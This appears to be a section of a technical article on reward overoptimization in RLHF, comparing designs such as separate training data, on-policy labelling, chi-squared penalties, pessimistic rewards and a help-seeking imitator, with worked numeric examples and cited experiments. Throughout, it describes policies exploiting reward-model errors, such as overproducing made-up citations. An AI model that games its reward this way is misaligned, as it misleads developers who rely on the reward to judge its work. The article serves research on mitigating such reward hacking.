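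## Which designs reduce the correlation or the harm it does?

The imitator's error contributes a factor of w to the optimized policy, and the reward model's error contributes a factor of exp(e/β). A developer can make the two errors less dependent on each other, reduce either one, or change the penalty so that a large overestimate no longer has an exponential effect.

### Separate data, annotators and backbones

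Training the two models on separate data removes only the dependence that comes from accidents of a particular sample. Let w̄(y) and ē(y) be the averages of w and e at output y over all the datasets that the developer might have collected from the same people. Leaving aside outputs that people never produce, the expected covariance is

E[Cov_h(w, e)] = Cov_h(w̄, ē) + E_h[ Cov_data(w(y), e(y)) ],

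where Cov_data is taken over possible datasets at a fixed output. Suppose a few demonstrations happen to contain made-up citations, and the developer also uses those demonstrations as the preferred responses in comparisons. Both w and e are then too high for made-up citations, which adds to the second term. Independent datasets make that term zero. They don't remove the first term, which contains the habits that all the annotators share, the effects of a shared backbone, and a cautious imitator's tendency to overproduce rare outputs.

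Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, uses this kind of separation. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action and relies on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high because an action is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated. Double Q-learning keeps two estimates based on separate experience, and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it. Suppose ten responses all have a true value of 0 and each estimate has an error variance of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, while an independent second estimate of the same response averages 0. But if half the error variance comes from a bias that both estimates share and the rest is independent noise, the second estimate averages 0.77. Unlimited data would remove the noise and raise that average to 1.09, because the choice would then depend entirely on the shared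 bias.

Splitting the data in half also roughly doubles the variance of each model's sampling error, because each model has half as much data. Cross-fitting, which Chernozhukov and colleagues developed for statistical estimation in a 2018 paper, recovers much of the lost precision. It fits auxiliary models on one half of the data, uses them to compute an estimate on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. A developer could similarly train two pairs of imitator and reward model, swapping the halves between pairs, and use each resulting policy for half of the prompts. Averaging the two imitators and the two reward models before optimization would make their errors correlated again, because both averages would depend on all the data.

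Using different annotators for the imitator and the reward model prevents them from sharing the habits of individual annotators, but not a preference for agreeable answers that both groups have. Using different backbones removes some of the shared errors inherited from pretraining, but it can also make PPO much less effective. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, PPO lost most of its benefit even when the reward model came from another branch of the same pretrained network.

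### Labels on the imitator's own responses

Developers can instead reduce the reward error where the imitator is most likely to expose it, by having annotators judge the imitator's responses. Divide the possible responses into K regions, and suppose that the reward model learns one score per region, with an error variance of 1 divided by the number of labels there. With n labels in total, the covariance between w and the squared error is on average

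(Σw − K) / n if the labels are on human responses,

(K − Σ(1/w)) / n if they are on the imitator's,

where the sums run over regions. This is the covariance that a developer ignores when using an accuracy measured on human outputs in a bound for the optimized policy.

Suppose two regions each contain half of what people write, but the imitator puts 80% of its responses in one and 20% in the other. The covariance is zero if the labels are on human responses and −1.1/n if they are on the imitator's responses, because the region the imitator overproduces then has the more accurate score. If all regions are equally common among people, the covariance is never positive with labels on the imitator's responses.

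The correlation is harder to remove in rare regions. Region B contains 0.1% of human outputs and 1% of the imitator's. Labeling the imitator's outputs instead of human outputs reduces the covariance for B from 9.0/n to 0.9/n, but it stays positive. Out of 10,000 labels, B gets about 100 instead of 10, and the other responses get 9,900.

New responses also need to be labelled as the policy changes. Suppose the imitator gives some region a probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 10β. Ten thousand labelled responses from the imitator will almost certainly include none from that region. But the optimized policy gives the region a probability of about 2%, so ten thousand of its responses will include about 215 from there. Labelling these can correct the error, but the next policy may then favour another region that the reward model overrates and nobody has labelled.

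Huang, Zhan and colleagues cite several studies in which fresh human or AI feedback reduced overoptimization, but note that collecting it is costly and often impractical.

### A penalty that grows faster

Replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty limits how much a large overestimate can raise an output's probability. The policy now maximizes

E_π[r̂] − (β/2) · χ²(π‖π0).

(Huang, Zhan and colleagues include the factor ½ in their definition of the divergence, so they write the penalty as β times the divergence.) As long as β is at least the imitator's average score minus the lowest score, the solution is

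π(y) = π0(y) · [ 1 + (r̂(y) − E_π0[r̂]) / β ].

For smaller β, the lowest-scoring outputs get zero probability and the formula needs a different constant. The imitator's error still enters as a factor of w, but the reward model's score enters linearly instead of exponentially.

In the region-B example with β = 1, the optimized policy gives the region 5.6% probability under the χ² penalty and 50% under the KL penalty. If the two errors fall in separate regions, the affected regions get 1.5% under χ² and 10% under KL. So coincident errors do more damage than separate ones under both penalties.

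However, the same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. The χ² penalty also gives B about 50% at a lower β of 0.09. The reward model in this example gives only two different scores, so the two penalties produce exactly the same range of policies as β varies. χ² can have an advantage only when there are at least three different scores.

Suppose the imitator gives an ordinary response 79% of the time, a good one 20% and one from region B 1%. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, but the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 4.6:

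| Policy | Good response | Region B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 20% | 1% | 0.180 |
| KL penalty, β = 7 | 22% | 1.9% | 0.185 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.84 | 27% | 9.7% | 0.080 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.5 | 50% | 9.7% | 0.307 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.25 | 80% | 18% | 0.435 |

With the KL penalty, no value of β raises the average true reward above 0.185. The χ² penalty does much better because it penalizes a large increase in a rare response's probability more heavily than a moderate increase in a common one's. It can still be too weak, and at β = 0.1 the average true reward is −0.17. The χ² penalty also would not help in this way if the imitator produced the overrated responses as often as the good ones.

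The closed form shows when the χ² penalty is safe. While no output has been reduced to zero probability,

E_π[r*] − E_π0[r*] = Cov_π0(r*, r̂) / β.

True reward therefore rises whenever it is positively correlated with learned reward on the imitator's outputs. In the example, a correlation of 0.24 is enough. With the KL penalty, true reward rises when its covariance with exp(r̂/β) is positive. That covariance can be negative even when true and learned reward are positively correlated.

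### What researchers have proved and measured for χ²

Huang, Zhan and colleagues' proof uses a related property. For any policy π,

E_π[e] − E_π0[e] − (β/2) · χ²(π‖π0) ≤ Var_π0(e) / (2β).

The most that reward error can add to the score grows with the square root of the χ² divergence. This bound holds however e is related to w or r*. The penalty grows with the divergence itself, so it eventually exceeds the most that the error can add. A KL penalty gives a limit of this form only if the tails of the errors meet an extra condition.

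The resulting guarantee has one term proportional to β, for improvements the penalty prevents, and another proportional to 1/β, for remaining overoptimization. Balancing them requires knowing how well the imitator covers the policy one hopes to match, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. Their guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they prove that no comparable guarantee is possible for general preferences, which may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

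They implement the idea by changing one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio π/π0, their method, χPO, uses the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to combining χ² and KL penalties. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
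| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The large differences are at settings where DPO fails, and χPO stays much closer to the imitator at the same β. At their best settings, the two methods differ by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of either result. So the experiment shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β or too much training, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are tuned.

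Laidlaw and colleagues derive a similar penalty in a different way. Their lower bound on the gain in true reward suggests subtracting λ · √χ², with λ = ŝ · √(1 − ρ²). Here ŝ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the base policy, and ρ is the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward under that policy. The penalty is therefore weaker when the learned reward is more reliable. The "correlated" in their title refers to ρ, not to the correlation between the imitator's and the reward model's errors.

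For agents that act over many steps, the penalty for departing from the base policy can apply to how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, because a small change in behavior at each step can lead to very different states. In a simulator of insulin treatment, slightly smaller doses led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. KL penalties on individual actions never did better than the base policy in that simulator, while χ² penalties on the states and actions reached achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. For a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, penalizing individual actions is equivalent to penalizing the states and actions reached.

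In their language-model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one for the learned reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.37 for the base policy, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a penalty at all. The difference between KL and χ² was smaller than the spread between the KL runs. The figure for each penalty is from the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally couldn't measure during training.

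None of these experiments varied the imitator's error. A χ² penalty treats whatever the imitator produces as familiar, including its errors. In the region-B example with β = 1, the policy gives B 5.6% with the faulty imitator but would give it only 0.6% with a perfect one.

### Rewards that assume the worst

A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. The theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) divides the gap between such a policy and the optimal one into three parts: intrinsic uncertainty, spurious correlation and optimization error. Spurious correlation arises because the same dataset determines both the estimated rewards and the policy that maximizes them. The policy therefore favors actions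 whose rewards the data happen to overestimate, even when there is only one decision to make.

For example, suppose 100 responses have a true value of 0 and one rating each, while another response has a true value of 1 and 100 ratings. Each rating has noise with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 100 single ratings averages about 2.5, so choosing the response with the highest average rating almost always selects one with a true value of 0. Subtracting three standard errors from each average before choosing selects the better response about 99% of the time.

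Suppose a penalty Γ(y) is, with high probability, at least as large as the reward error at every output. Maximizing r̂ − Γ then gives a policy that falls short of any comparison policy π° by at most 2 · E_π°[Γ]. The average is over the comparison policy's outputs, so huge errors on other outputs don't affect the bound. According to Jin, Yang and Wang, such a penalty eliminates the spurious correlation, but no method can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty.

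This design acts on e. Γ is large where comparisons are rare, so the penalty lowers scores in the regions where w tends to exceed 1, which can make the covariance of the two errors negative. But Γ covers only the uncertainty its designer modeled. If annotators prefer agreement 3 to 1 across a million comparisons, the statistical uncertainty is almost zero, so the penalty leaves the bias in place.

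Pessimism can also make a policy too cautious. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties based on the widest possible range of values as overly pessimistic and favors penalties based on the variance in the data. If ratings can range over ten points but have a standard deviation of one, a range-based penalty is about ten times as large as a variance-based one, ignoring constant factors.

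Zhu and colleagues use no explicit penalty. On each pass through the comparisons, they train the reward model a little and then move the recorded choices toward its predictions. The model learns the true preference for frequently compared pairs before their recorded choices change much, while a pair compared once has almost no influence. In their example with one unlucky comparison, response C no longer gets an infinite score. C is as bad as response B, but if all scores start out equal, it should end up roughly halfway between B and the good response A, because the method ignores the misleading comparison without assuming that C is bad.

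### A recent test of pessimistic rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that still has a given correlation ρ with the learned reward under the base policy. They prove that

(gain in r*)/s* ≥ ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ²(π‖π0) − g² ),

where g is the gain in learned reward in units of ŝ, and s* is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. This bound is the exact worst case, so it is at least as tight as Laidlaw and colleagues'. For the χ² policies in the table of good responses and region B, the second square root is zero and the bound equals the actual gain. At β = 0.5 that gain is 0.28 standard deviations, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees only 0.14.

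Liu and colleagues compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' in the same kinds of environment. Their policies did better under the worst-case reward, as expected since their method maximizes it, and stayed competitive under the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, they also sampled 1,000 other reward functions at each of several correlations, and their policies had higher and steadier averages over a wide range of correlations. Part of the advantage came from training the network that estimates the χ² divergence more thoroughly, which also improved Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

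For language models, they also tried an ensemble of reward models, the design Eisenstein and colleagues studied. The ensemble raised true reward only slightly above the base policy's and did worse than their method under the worst-case reward. This fits the earlier finding that an ensemble can't remove an error its members share.

The method needs a value for ρ, but Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one. For language models, they tried several values and used 0.4. They acknowledge that allowing every reward with the right correlation can make a policy too cautious. A version that considers only weighted sums of known features addresses this, but it loses some of its advantage when the true reward depends on other features.

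The theorem excludes policies that do things the base policy never does, because the worst-case reward for those things has no limit. The tested policies sometimes did them, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case figures. They separately reported how much time the policies spent in unfamiliar situations. The worst-case figures are therefore least informative about the situations where an imitator and a reward model are most likely to be wrong together.

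### An imitator that asks for help

The designs so far leave the imitator's own error in place. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator what to do. Cohen and colleagues suggest using this imitator as the anchor for reinforcement learning.

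The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their probability given the data. It keeps a model if that model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the models ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.

For example, an imitator might assign probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to three models of the demonstrator. The models predict that the demonstrator makes up a citation 1%, 10% and 50% of the time, respectively, and otherwise gives a plain answer. With α = 0.1, the imitator drops the third model. It then makes up a citation 1% of the time, gives a plain answer 90% of the time, and asks for help the other 9%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would make up a citation 5.7% of the time. With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps the third model and asks for help 49% of the time.

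If the true model of the demonstrator is among those that remain, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. In the notation used here, w is at most 1 everywhere. Theorem 4 in Cohen and colleagues' paper follows directly. Lowering the probabilities in the anchor can only increase log(π/π0), so for every policy π,

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator).

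Any policy within a KL budget b of this imitator is therefore also within b of the demonstrator. The proof doesn't depend on the reward, so the bound holds even if the reward model is bad, although a bad reward model can still affect which policy training selects within the budget. The errors therefore can't combine in the way that gave region B half of the policy's probability, and a policy within a finite budget can never do something the demonstrator would never do.

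However, the guarantee is only as strong as a KL limit relative to the demonstrator. In the region-B example, the KL-regularized policy diverges from the faulty imitator by 1.6 nats. A policy allowed to diverge from people by the same amount could still give B a probability of 32%, because people sometimes produce it. It could even raise the probability of a behavior that people show once in a million times to about 15%. The pessimistic imitator also copies any bad habits people have.

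The true model remains with probability at least 1 − δ only if α is smaller than δ times that model's prior probability. If describing the demonstrator takes 1,000 bits, the prior is about 2^(−1000), and α has to be smaller still. With α this small, many models remain at first, so the imitator queries the demonstrator often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rarer over time, in that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But the requests may never stop. The result allows a probability of 1/√t at step t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. It is also unclear how to use the design when each step is a token. An imitator with a 1% chance of asking at each token would ask at least once in 99.3% of 500-token responses.

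Nobody has tested the method on a language model, because the exact calculation is intractable. Cohen and colleagues see an ensemble of imitators as a possible step toward approximating it, but they are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. For example, if five imitators share a backbone and all give region B ten times its human probability, the lowest estimate is still ten times too high.
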